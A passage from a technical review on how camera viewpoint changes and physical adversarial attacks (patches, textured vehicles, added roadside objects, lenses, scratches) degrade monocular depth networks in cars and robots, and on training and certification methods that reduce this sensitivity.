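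The tester would give each attack its own range of limits, justified separately, rather than one shared budget. The noise limits could run from 1/255 to 8/255, with a check of whether people notice the change. The camera pose limits could come from recordings of how far a robot's camera moves and tilts in normal use. The tester would then plot error against allowed change for each attack, with different units on the two horizontal axes.

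The random conditions make the curves easier to interpret. Suppose a network's AbsRel is 5% at the starting views, 5.5% with random noise, 30% with computed noise, 9% at random poses and 18% at searched poses. Noise would then be the more damaging deliberate attack, but camera movement would be the larger everyday problem. Comparing only computed noise with searched poses would miss the everyday problem.

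Moving the camera changes the true depth, so the scoring has to account for that change. A new pose can bring the camera closer to a surface or reveal a difficult object, which noise cannot do. The tester would therefore score the whole image and, separately, only the surfaces visible in both the starting and new views, reporting both scores in metres and after alignment.

A final test would use short videos, because an attack that causes a moderate error for two seconds could affect a robot more than one that causes an enormous error in a single frame. The camera would move past the worst pose at a realistic speed while the tester counted the frames with large errors. For noise, the tester would compare one pattern reused on every frame with new noise for each frame, and record the delay in producing the new noise.

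## What viewpoint failures mean for cars, robots and other deployed systems

Cameras usually reach unusual poses through ordinary use and maintenance, without anyone searching for a pose that causes errors. A mechanic replaces a windshield and shifts the camera mounted behind it, or a robot arm turns its wrist to look into a drawer. The depth network then receives a view unlike most of its training photographs, and the rest of the system may use the depth map as if nothing had changed.

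### How cameras end up at unusual angles

Car cameras turn the least because they are rigidly mounted. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) reports that their roll is usually less than 3°. Heat, vibration and stress in the mount can shift them slowly. *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines cameras with lidar (laser scanners that measure distance), treats 0.5° as a realistic drift in the field. Braking also briefly tips the car's nose down. On a steady slope, the car tilts with the road, so the camera keeps its angle to the ground, but the view changes at the foot or crest of a hill, where the road ahead slopes differently from the road under the car.

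Repairs can cause larger shifts. In a pitch check for the Model S, Tesla accepts a forward camera with a pitch between +1° and −3°. On the Model Y, one turn of an adjustment wrench changes the pitch by 0.5° to 1.5°, according to Tesla (2023). The car then calibrates its cameras while someone drives it, typically for 20 to 25 miles, and features such as automatic emergency braking stay off until the process ends, according to the owner's manual page *Calibrating Cameras*. After anyone moves a camera, a technician has to delete the old calibration to reduce the risk of "unwanted Autopilot behavior", according to Tesla's *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot*.

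Calibration gives the car's software the direction the camera points, but this protects a depth network only if the network receives that direction or a later step corrects the distances. In the earlier example, the camera is 1.5 m above flat ground and the network treats the image centre as the horizon. If the camera pitches down by 3° and nothing corrects for it, the network would estimate that a ground point 20 m away is 67 m away.

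Other ways to estimate distance are far less sensitive to pitch. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* estimates distance from the apparent height of licence plate characters, whose real height is standardised. If the camera's pitch is 3° and the software misjudges it by 1°, the estimated distance changes by only 0.09%. Under the horizon rule, a 1° error turns 20 m into 26 m.

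Some owners mount cameras themselves. For example, the driver-assistance device *comma four* attaches with adhesive tape. Verizon Connect's *Camera alignment examples* warns installers of road-facing dashcams that misalignment may result in false events, too many events or no events.

Cameras on drones, robots and phones turn much further. A drone that flies a circle of 20 m radius at 10 m/s has to bank about 27°, and a camera fixed to its frame rolls with it. A camera on a robot's wrist can point in almost any direction. People turn phones by 90° to take portrait photographs.

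It's hard to establish how many of these systems depend on single-image depth. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the π-Jack attack, wrote in 2024 that Tesla had already put it into production cars and that Waymo and Toyota had also adopted it. Their references for Waymo and Toyota are research publications, which show interest but not use on the road. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Lin and colleagues wrote more cautiously that Tesla had been exploring its integration. There is little public evidence about which networks run in current cars or how much weight the cars give them, so error figures for public networks are a weak guide to any particular vehicle.

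### From a turned camera to misplaced objects

Zhan and colleagues traced how a depth error affects SAM 3D, a system that a robot might use to plan its movements. SAM 3D takes a photograph, outlines of the objects in it and a 3D position for every pixel. For each object, it predicts a shape and a placement, meaning the object's position, orientation and size.

Researchers used 236 sequences from Aria Digital Twin, a dataset of indoor recordings from head-worn cameras with matching 3D models. They rotated each view in software by up to 30° in roll and 20° in pitch or yaw. They then reversed the known rotation in the reconstructed scenes and compared these with the results from the original view.

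The first errors appeared in the depth networks. With MoGe, the shape of a typical object changed by about 1.0% of the object's diagonal under pitch or yaw and 1.6% under roll. Depth Anything 3, UniDepthV2, Metric3D v2 and single-image VGGT changed by similar or slightly larger amounts. For all of these networks, AbsRel for the whole image barely changed, and it fell under pitch, but the error in surface orientation grew by 4° to 6° under roll. A robot developer who monitored only AbsRel would have missed these errors.

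The predicted object shapes stayed accurate, with orientation errors below 2°, but the placements did not. The table compares results using the dataset's true depth with those using MoGe's estimates. In half the tests, a separate program, FoundationPose, placed the objects instead of SAM 3D. The last column gives the change in the share of object pairs whose reconstructed shapes overlap.

| Depth | Placement by | Orientation error | Position drift, relative to object size | Size drift | Overlapping pairs (percentage points) |
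|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | SAM 3D | 4.1° | 2.9% | 2.3% | −1.0 |
| MoGe | SAM 3D | 4.7° | 8.3% | 6.4% | +6.4 |
| True | FoundationPose | 2.4° | 2.0% | 2.3% | +19.2 |
| MoGe | FoundationPose | 2.9° | 4.1% | 6.4% | +5.2 |

Replacing true depth with MoGe's estimates nearly tripled the drift in position and size when SAM 3D placed the objects. It added only 0.6° to the orientation error, most of which was present even with true depth. SAM 3D itself is therefore sensitive to camera rotation, and a better depth network would fix only part of the problem. Four other reconstruction systems had orientation errors of 2.8° to 6.1°.

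The overlaps are predicted collisions, such as a reconstructed mug cutting into a reconstructed bowl. They could lead a robot's planner to reject a safe movement or plan a path through space that an object occupies. But the largest increase in overlaps came with true depth and the steadiest placements, so depth error can't be their main cause in general.

Zhan and colleagues also correlated MoGe's depth errors with the placement errors, but these results are less convincing. Under roll, the size of the rotation error in the depth had a correlation of 0.65 with the rotation error in the placement. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, was 0.30 and no longer statistically significant. The comparison between true and estimated depth is better evidence that depth errors cause placement errors.

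They then turned a real depth camera mounted on the wrist of a Franka robot arm. When SAM 3D placed the objects, the orientation error was 8.2° with the sensor's depth and 8.1° with MoGe's. Position drift was 4.0 cm with the sensor and 13.9 cm with MoGe. The gap in centimetres probably exaggerates the harm, because this version of MoGe does not predict depth in metres. Relative to the size of the reconstructed objects, the drift rose only from 20% with the sensor to 23% with MoGe. With FoundationPose, position drift was 4.3 cm for both sources of depth.

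Even a 4 cm error could spoil a grasp, because a gripper that opens to 8 cm has only 1 cm to spare on either side of a 6 cm cup. But Zhan and colleagues did not have the robot grasp or avoid anything, so they showed harm only to its model of the scene.

### Sideways photographs

Phones create a simpler problem, because many store portrait photographs sideways with a tag that records how to rotate them. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) tested such photographs on models that reconstruct a scene from several images. These models estimate depth and camera poses together, but Shi and Gong scored only the poses.

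Each set had 12 photographs. In 30 scenes, Shi and Gong turned three of them sideways. In four other scenes from the benchmark ETH3D, they used photographs that the benchmark stores sideways. For each pair of cameras, they checked whether the predicted rotation and direction between them were both correct to within a threshold. The score is the share of correct pairs, averaged over thresholds from 0° to 30°.

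| Model | Score, all upright | Loss with three turned sideways | Loss with ETH3D's own sideways photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

VGGT-Ω lost the least accuracy, as it did in the depth tests on SpatialArena's rolled cameras. On the ETH3D sets, Depth Anything 3 scored 0.02 for pairs that included a sideways photograph, compared with 0.75 after Shi and Gong turned those photographs upright. With MapAnything, the sideways photographs also lowered the scores for pairs of upright ones, which were 0.44 with the sideways photographs in the set and 0.58 after those were turned upright. In one reconstruction by Depth Anything 3, the walls split into misaligned copies, so even good depth maps could produce a bad 3D model.

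A user is unlikely to notice the cause, because a photo viewer reads the orientation tag and shows the picture upright, but the official image-loading programs for four of the five models ignore it. The tag can also be wrong, as in the original ETH3D camera files, where it marks all 34 sideways photographs as upright.

The models' own confidence scores do not reliably identify bad viewpoints. A sideways photograph received lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons for Depth Anything 3 and 62% for MapAnything, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A robot that relied on such a score to reject bad views would miss many of them.

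Turning the photographs upright before loading them doesn't always help. π³'s score fell from 0.80 to 0.66 when Shi and Gong turned portrait photographs upright, because its loader stretches every photograph to the shape of the first. They also tried two programs that detect orientation, which turned at least 95% of the rotated photographs upright but wrongly turned 3 to 5% of those that were already upright. A program that estimates the direction of gravity made no such mistakes but corrected only 15% of the upside-down photographs.

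### Attacks that change the scene or the lens

An attacker could tilt a camera's mount, or block a robot's usual route to send it through a viewpoint where depth estimation fails, but demonstrations of either on a depth network are hard to find. Researchers have demonstrated several other physical attacks that alter the scene or the glass in front of the camera.

In an early attack, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues printed patches that pull the estimated depth of the area they cover towards a chosen value, either 3 m or 150 m (*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, 2020). The patches worked well on one network trained on KITTI but had a limited effect on another. Later patches by Cheng and colleagues, placed on a vehicle, caused average errors above 6 m in real driving video, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*.

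3D²Fool, the attack by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, covers a vehicle's whole surface with a computed texture. In a driving simulator, it changed Monodepth2's estimate of the vehicle's depth by 12.8 m on average, compared with 3.1 m for random colours. From the sides of the vehicle, the change exceeded 20 m. It worked over the full range of angles and at distances of 3 to 15 m, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the camera will be.

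The physical test used 300 phone photographs of a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla. Monodepth2 was trained on street scenes, so it presumably estimates depth as if the toy were a full-sized car further away. The reported errors of more than 10 m are therefore distances on the network's scale, not in the physical setup, since the phone must have been much closer than 10 m to a car about 20 cm long.

π-Jack adds an ordinary object, such as a pole or a clump of grass, near the road. The network then connects it with something more distant and misjudges that thing's depth. In 500 KITTI scenes with computer-inserted objects, Zheng and colleagues measured an average change of 14.75 m. For vehicles the median was 11.2 m, and for trees 19.7 m. The effect dropped by only 2 to 3 m on networks other than the one they had targeted.

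Kusakabe and colleagues tested their projected-light attack in a 1/12-scale model of a room. When they used it against Depth Anything V2, the estimated depth gap between a locker and its background shrank to 31% of its original size. The light is plainly visible, which limits its use as a hidden attack.

Two other attacks change the camera's optics. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) places an extra concave or convex lens in front of a car's camera. Of all these attacks, it comes closest to changing the camera's geometry, because it alters how large objects appear. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* studies small scratches that turn headlights or reflections into streaks. In recorded street scenes, the streaks made target vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. In the physical test, the estimates barely changed when the vehicle's lights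 were off.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result in physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patches of 2020 | A flat area in the scene | Wrong depth at the patch, mainly on one of two networks |
| 3D²Fool | A vehicle's surface | 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, on a scale model |
| π-Jack | An ordinary object near the road | 10.1 m on average in 200 real scenes |
| Projected light | Light on an object | Parts of objects vanish from the depth map of a model room |
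| Extra lens | The camera's optics | 2.7 m |
| Scratched cover | The camera's optics | About 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the networks, objects and distances differ. The errors for 3D²Fool, π-Jack and the scratched cover are also measured against the network's estimate without the attack, not against measured depth. Most of the targets were older driving networks.

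### From a wrong depth map to a wrong action

Tests with real cars show that a slightly misaligned camera can affect driving, although they don't identify a depth network as the cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, had a Honda Civic's windshield replaced and its camera mounted at the wrong angle. The trade magazine FenderBender reported in *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) that the car's lane-departure warning and automatic braking then had problems. I-CAR's *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017) puts the misalignment at as little as 1°. FenderBender's *ADAS calibrations* gives 0.6° and says correct calibration could compensate for it.

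Ascential Technologies (2025), which makes calibration equipment, tested a 2024 Nissan Altima after good and deliberately poor calibrations. After the poor calibrations, the car failed criteria for lane warnings, collision warnings and emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians. Autobody News' *Testing indicates ADAS may also drift or need calibration after normal use* describes photographs of the car hitting a target vehicle and a pedestrian dummy. The company has a commercial interest in such results, and the tests covered the radar as well as the camera, so they don't show how much the camera contributed to the failures.

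The Civic's braking figures help show why the same percentage error in depth can be more dangerous at higher speed. At 25 mph, a correctly working system begins to brake 53 feet (16 m) from the obstacle, about 1.5 seconds before it would hit. Suppose a similar system decides when to brake by dividing the estimated distance by the car's speed, and it overestimates distances by 30%. It would start braking at 12.4 m and still avoid the obstacle, because hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 7.8 m. If the same rule applied at 50 mph, the car would start braking at 25 m but need 31 m to stop, and would hit the obstacle at more than 20 mph.

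A system that instead measures its closing speed from successive depth estimates might not be affected at all, because distance and speed would both be 30% too high and the time to impact would still be correct. Estimating the risk of collision from an error in a depth map therefore requires knowing how the car uses the depth.

Zheng and colleagues tested this link for π-Jack in simulated driving. With no other traffic, the attack led to improper lane changes at a rate of 63.4% and abrupt braking at 55.0%. In traffic, the probability of a collision was 42.4%. All three figures were zero without the attack. The simulated car used BEVDet, which detects objects from several cameras, instead of the single-image depth networks used in the other tests. The simulation therefore shows that an added object can mislead a driving system, but it does not show that a wrong depth map from one image caused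 the collisions. They did not test a real self-driving car, because of cost and safety.

There is less evidence for camera viewpoint. It is hard to find published tests in which turning the camera causes a known depth network to make errors that lead a vehicle or robot to act wrongly.

### What other sensors and frames can expose

Lidar and radar measure distance without a gravity prior, so they can reveal that a camera-based estimate is wrong. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* does not test systems that combine these sensors with a camera, but notes that the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives the damaged camera. Zheng and colleagues recommend extra sensors to defend against π-Jack, but point out that this conflicts with the camera-only approach of makers such as Tesla.

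A second camera is a weaker safeguard. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reports a test in which a commercial stereo camera with a scratch in front of only one lens measured a surface as 2 m away when it was 21 m away. Tilting a stereo camera leaves both images undamaged, so comparing them can still give the correct distance. But running a single-image network on each image separately would not help much, because both cameras tilt together and the network would probably make similar errors on both images.

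Successive frames can expose an error in scale. Suppose a network places a parked car at 26 m when it is 20 m away. After the car carrying the camera drives 5 m closer, the true distance is 15 m, and a network with the same 30% error would report 19.5 m. The estimate has fallen by 6.5 m, but the wheel rotation shows only 5 m of travel, so the software can detect the mismatch and correct the scale.

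In the 3D²Fool tests, Manydepth, which uses several frames, had an error of 6.8 m, about half that of Monodepth2. Robustdepth, trained on simulated bad weather, had an error of only 2.2 m. Its training may have protected it from this attack more than the extra frames protected Manydepth.

An error's short duration also limits its harm. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, dangerous reactions became less common when the added object influenced the estimate for less than 100 milliseconds. The car in the earlier example would cross its 10 cm bad region in 10 milliseconds, but a tilted mount would not limit the error's duration in this way.

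A car can also check whether its camera has shifted. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) describes a network that compares camera and lidar data in real time and detects when they no longer line up, for example after a temperature change. Small shifts may do little damage if the system allows for them. In simulated tests with a camera angle error of 0.5°, the object detector in *MambaFusion* kept 96.7% of its normal performance, or 98.1% with a module that realigns the two kinds of data. At 2°, the module roughly halved the drop in performance.

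Automatic correction can make a camera's misalignment worse. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested a method that estimates the misalignment between a camera and a lidar from ordinary driving data and then corrects it. One version of the method increased an initial error of 1.25° to 6.24°, and another increased it to 8.14°. When the initial error was 7.52°, one version barely changed it and the other raised it to 9.09°. A car that applied such corrections without checking them could turn a small, harmless tilt into a serious one.

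## Ways to make depth networks less sensitive to viewpoint

Networks learn much of their sensitivity to camera pose from upright training photographs, so the most direct remedy is to train them on other poses. A developer who can't retrain a network can sometimes correct the image before estimating depth or use additional images of the scene.

### Training on more camera angles

The simplest approach is to train the network more often on the few photographs taken from unusual camera poses. Zhao and colleagues tried this with their small indoor network, and it made the depth estimates worse. Repetition adds no new images, and it gives the rare poses more weight at the expense of the common ones.

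Creating new views from the training photographs worked better. During training, a program picks a camera rotation, warps the photograph with the matrix KRK⁻¹ and recalculates the depth at every pixel, so nobody has to measure new depths. This reduced the network's errors, and combining it with information about the camera pose reduced them further. The combination also helped on poses absent from the training set and with other network designs.

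Yang and colleagues added similar rotations, along with mirror images, to the usual training of BTS, an older depth network. Accuracy improved slightly on NYU Depth v2, where AbsRel fell from 17.8% to 16.9% and δ1 rose from 74.7% to 75.5%. Errors also fell on SUN RGB-D, a different indoor dataset. These scores are averages over standard test photographs, so they don't measure how well the network copes with a camera rolled by 60°.

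Simulating a change in camera position requires the scene's depth, so rotating a photograph isn't enough. *Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gets the depth from lidar and a network that fills the gaps between laser points. The method turns street photographs into coloured 3D points, places cars and other objects in new positions, and renders the result from altered camera poses. Training on these images raised the average precision of object detectors by 26 to 48% relative to their original scores. The method could also supply training images for a depth network, but this result doesn't show how much they would help, because the detectors output boxes around objects instead of depth maps, and the new object positions probably account for part of the gain.

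### Telling the network how the camera is held

Zhao and colleagues also gave the network the camera's height, pitch and roll. They left out its horizontal position and compass direction because a room has no natural reference point or direction for measuring them.

The network receives this information as an extra image channel, the map of an empty room's floor and ceiling also used in the experiment without photographs. Each pixel represents the depth at which its line of sight meets one of these surfaces. For a level camera 1.5 m above the floor with a focal length of 500 pixels, the depth at a pixel 250 pixels below the image centre is 3 m. If the camera pitches down by 10°, the depth at the same pixel falls to 2.25 m. Depths near the horizon would be enormous, so the program takes the arctangent of every depth, which keeps the values below π/2.

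A simpler version, which filled three channels with the camera's height, pitch and roll repeated at every pixel, worked less well. Pitch affects depth differently at the top and bottom of an image, and a convolutional network, which applies the same operation everywhere, can't easily infer this difference from constant channels.

The camera pose has to come from a motion sensor, a known camera mount or another network, and errors in the pose can cause errors in the predicted depth. If the program assumes a height of 1.5 m but the camera is at 1.2 m, every floor depth in the extra channel is 25% too large.

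Some newer multi-view networks can also take camera information as input, but correct camera data doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues measured 3D reconstructions by F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy and completeness. With the true camera data, MapAnything's score on ETH3D rose from 0.26 to 0.75, but the average score of one version of Depth Anything 3 fell from 0.67 to 0.22. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks follow the extra input even when its format or scale conflicts with the images.

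### Turning the image upright

If the camera's roll is known, a program can rotate the photograph upright, run the network, and rotate the depth map back. Rotating the map doesn't change its depth values.

Pitch is harder to undo. Suppose a camera with a vertical field of view of 60° points 60° downwards. It covers 30° to 90° below the horizon, while a level camera with the same lens would reach only 30° below. The two views barely overlap, so the tilted image contains almost nothing that belongs in the levelled one.

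A phone at rest can find the direction of gravity with its accelerometer, but acceleration distorts the reading. In a car braking at 3 m/s², the apparent direction of gravity tilts by about 17°. When the drone from the earlier example banks 27° to fly in a circle, its accelerometer would indicate that it is level. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, can correct such errors for a while, but its own errors accumulate.

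Estimating roll from the image removes the need for a sensor, but the estimator that Tang and colleagues used on their depth images was off by 25.9° on average. Correcting a nearly upright photograph with it could therefore increase the tilt.

Programs that detect only quarter turns are more reliable, but they too can introduce more errors than they fix when rotated photographs are rare. Suppose a program corrects 96% of sideways photographs and wrongly turns 4% of upright ones. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, 20 of them sideways, it would correct about 19 and wrongly turn about 39, leaving about 40 sideways. When Shi and Gong ran two such programs on sets with no rotated photographs, every model's camera-pose score fell by 0.03 to 0.06.

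The gravity estimator that Shi and Gong tested did better, recovering 84 to 98% of the accuracy that the models lost when three of 12 photographs were sideways, but it missed most upside-down photographs. They also advise padding the corrected photographs instead of cropping or stretching them to a common shape. They evaluated camera poses rather than depth, so the benefit for depth is still unmeasured.

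Zhan and colleagues use gravity later in the process. Their refinement leaves the depth map alone and rotates the objects that SAM 3D has reconstructed from it. It looks for the rotation that keeps an object's surface close to the points in the depth map while also making

1 − (u·g)²

small. Here u is the object's upright direction and g the direction of gravity, both of length 1. An object that leans by 10° scores 0.03. An upside-down object scores 0, the same as an upright one, so this term can't correct it.

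The table shows the average change in an object's orientation when the camera turns, before and after the refinement.

| Depth | Placement by | Aria dataset, before | Aria dataset, after | Robot arm, before | Robot arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or from a sensor | SAM 3D | 4.1° | 2.2° | 8.2° | 6.6° |
| MoGe | SAM 3D | 4.7° | 2.4° | 8.1° | 6.7° |
| True or from a sensor | FoundationPose | 2.4° | 5.3° | 6.0° | 5.9° |
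| MoGe | FoundationPose | 2.9° | 7.5° | 6.4° | 6.5° |

With true depth and SAM 3D, the refinement reduced the orientation error on the dataset by 47.1%. The reduction on the robot arm was only 19%. When FoundationPose placed the objects, the refinement more than doubled the error on the dataset. FoundationPose may already fit each object closely to the measured points, in which case a rough assumption about the object's upright direction would make a good estimate worse.

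Zhan and colleagues took the gravity direction from the dataset, so their result doesn't include the errors a real estimator would make. The method assumes that objects stand normally, so it would tend to tilt a bottle lying on its side. Better orientation didn't always make the scene more plausible. With true depth and SAM 3D, turning the camera reduced the share of overlapping objects by 1.0 percentage point without the refinement but increased it by 4.5 points with the refinement.

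### Training on the hardest views

When training views are rotated at random, the network already handles many of them well. Adversarial training instead concentrates on the views where the network's errors are largest.

*Adversarial View-Consistent Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation* applies this idea to the depth map rather than the photograph. One branch of its network predicts depth, and another chooses an imaginary camera movement. The method converts the predicted and true depth maps to 3D points and calculates how each set would look after the movement. During training, the second branch learns to choose movements that make the two results differ, while the depth branch learns to make them agree. A penalty discourages very large movements. The second branch is needed only during training.

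Comparing predicted and true depth from a new direction can expose errors that look small from the front. Suppose a network places the edge of a table at 2.2 m when it is 2 m away, and the wall behind it is 6 m away. With a focal length of 500 pixels, moving the imaginary camera 20 cm sideways shifts the true edge by 50 pixels and the predicted edge by about 45. In the strip between the two edges, the comparison is between the table's depth and the wall's, so the error rises from 0.2 m to about 4 m.

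On NYU Depth v2, the method reduced DORN's AbsRel from 11.5% to 11.0%. In a separate comparison, AbsRel was 11.9% without imaginary movements, 11.5% with random ones and 11.0% with adversarial ones. The advantage of adversarial movements is uncertain, because the paper also reports an error of 14.7% for what it describes as the same baseline. The network is also trained only on the original photographs, with no rolled or tilted inputs, so the method has no obvious way to weaken the gravity prior.

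*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* changes the input images, but for object classifiers rather than depth networks. Like ViewFool, the method searches for a distribution of viewpoints that fool the classifier, but its distribution can have several peaks. It then trains the classifier on images from those viewpoints and searches again. To save time, it shares viewpoint distributions between objects, since an angle that makes one car hard to recognise often does the same for another.

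A developer could train a depth network in the same way, because a renderer supplies the true depth for each new view. But the searches would be slow. If each search took 5,000 renderings, as in ViewFool, and each rendering took a tenth of a second, searching 1,000 rooms once would take almost six days. The developer would have to repeat the searches as the network improved. Sharing bad viewpoints between rooms would also be harder, since a pose that looks into a corner in one room may be inside a wardrobe in another. Unless the developer removed views with rendering faults, the network would train partly on images that no camera could take.

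### More photographs and video

VGGT-Ω, which was trained on sets of images and video, had an error of 16.8% on SpatialArena's most strongly rolled views, while the three other networks compared had errors of at least 23.5%. Each network received one photograph at a time, so VGGT-Ω couldn't use parallax in this test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that VGGT-Ω leads because its training included more varied camera orientations, and they recommend training on rolled images and on views that look up or down. But VGGT-Ω was also more accurate on upright images of the same scenes, and both its error and MoGe-3's roughly doubled on the side cameras. Relative to upright performance, VGGT-Ω was therefore hardly less sensitive to viewpoint than MoGe-3. A developer could test the explanation by training the same network with and without rolled views.

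Video gives a network parallax, which depends on distance, and a purely geometric calculation from it would give the same depths at any camera roll. Yet in SpatialArena, all 15 models that processed every video clip without extra inputs did worse on the side cameras. DVD had the smallest gap, but its error was already 35.0% on the front clips, compared with 8.3% for VGGT-Ω. Besides the difference in scenery, a likely reason is that the networks still rely on learned expectations when parallax is available, and a camera that stays rolled gives them no upright frame.

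Using several views did reduce a different error, the tendency to place distant surfaces too close. Beyond 20 m, the multi-view networks underestimated distances in the clips by 13 to 36%, while ChronoDepth, a depth network built on a video generator, underestimated them by 45%. Dedicated video networks had overall errors of 37 to 51% on the new scenes, compared with 11.0% for VGGT-Ω.

### Guarantees against camera movement

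Tests on a sample of views can miss a view between them where the network fails. Certification instead tries to prove that a network's output stays the same for every camera movement within a limit. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*.

Their method classifies an object from many camera poses drawn at random around the actual one and returns the most common label. Suppose the movements along one direction follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes. The label then cannot change for any movement along that direction shorter than

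r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 10 cm and p = 0.9, r is about 12.8 cm. The reason is that moving the camera slightly changes the random poses only slightly, so a large majority can't disappear at once. The guarantee covers the vote, not the classifier's answer to a single photograph. It is also statistical, because the program estimates p from a limited number of samples.

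Rendering images from the other poses requires the scene's geometry because of parallax, so Hu and colleagues used a dense 3D point cloud of a room. They could guarantee a correct label for 81.7% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards. Their follow-up, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), needs fewer rendered images.

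Extending this to depth is difficult because the correct depth map changes as the camera moves. A useful guarantee would have to limit the error against a different true depth map at every pose, so voting on one fixed answer would not work. Certification also requires known geometry, but a robot with an accurate 3D model of its surroundings could read the depth directly from the model. Certification would therefore be most useful before deployment, to check a network in scanned rooms that resemble those where it will be used. Pure rotation avoids the need for geometry, but the practical test in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* was on a classifier.

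### Training against altered pixels

Depth networks have had adversarial training, but against changes to pixels rather than to the camera's viewpoint. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) insert a picture of a car into two street photographs taken from slightly different positions. They change up to a tenth of the pixels in the car picture, by any amount, to make the network overestimate the car's distance.

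The network estimates depth from the altered image, and a program uses that estimate to rebuild one clean photograph from the other. A wrong depth puts parts of the car in the wrong place in the rebuilt photograph. Training reduces the mismatch between the rebuilt photograph and the real one, so the method needs no measured depth.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* extends the tests. The table shows how far several attacks moved Monodepth2's estimate from its prediction for the clean image.

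| Attack on the object | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pixels changed by any amount | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| PGD noise with a limit of 0.1 | 11.68 m | 1.53 m |
| PGD noise with a limit of 0.2 | 17.10 m | 3.46 m |
| Patch over a tenth of the object | 2.71 m | 0.39 m |

The protection reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the average error on ordinary KITTI images from 2.13 to 2.16 m. It also worked on indoor scenes and on Manydepth, which uses several frames.

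Training turned a flat picture of the inserted car by up to 30° in either direction but left the street behind it as the KITTI camera recorded it. The network therefore got no practice with new camera viewpoints, and never saw a tilted road or a rolled horizon. The turning also contributed little to the defence. Without it, the error in the table's first row was 0.27 m instead of 0.25 m.

### Testing a remedy against a search

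No published study appears to have searched for adversarial viewpoints on a depth network before and after applying any of these remedies. The evidence for random rotation comes closest, but a network could improve at random poses and still make very large errors in a narrow range of poses.

The search for the worst view would have to start again on the retrained network. Suppose the worst view in a room has an AbsRel of 30%, and retraining reduces it to 12%. A new search might still find a view a metre away with an AbsRel of 28%, in which case retraining has mostly moved the large error to a different view. The test rooms should also be absent from the training data, since a network could memorise the depth of a room it has seen from hundreds of angles.

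Developers who train a network on views found by adversarial search should compare it with one trained on the same number of random views. Random views take far less computation to produce, and in *Adversarial View-Consistent Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation*, training on them gave almost half of the reported gain.
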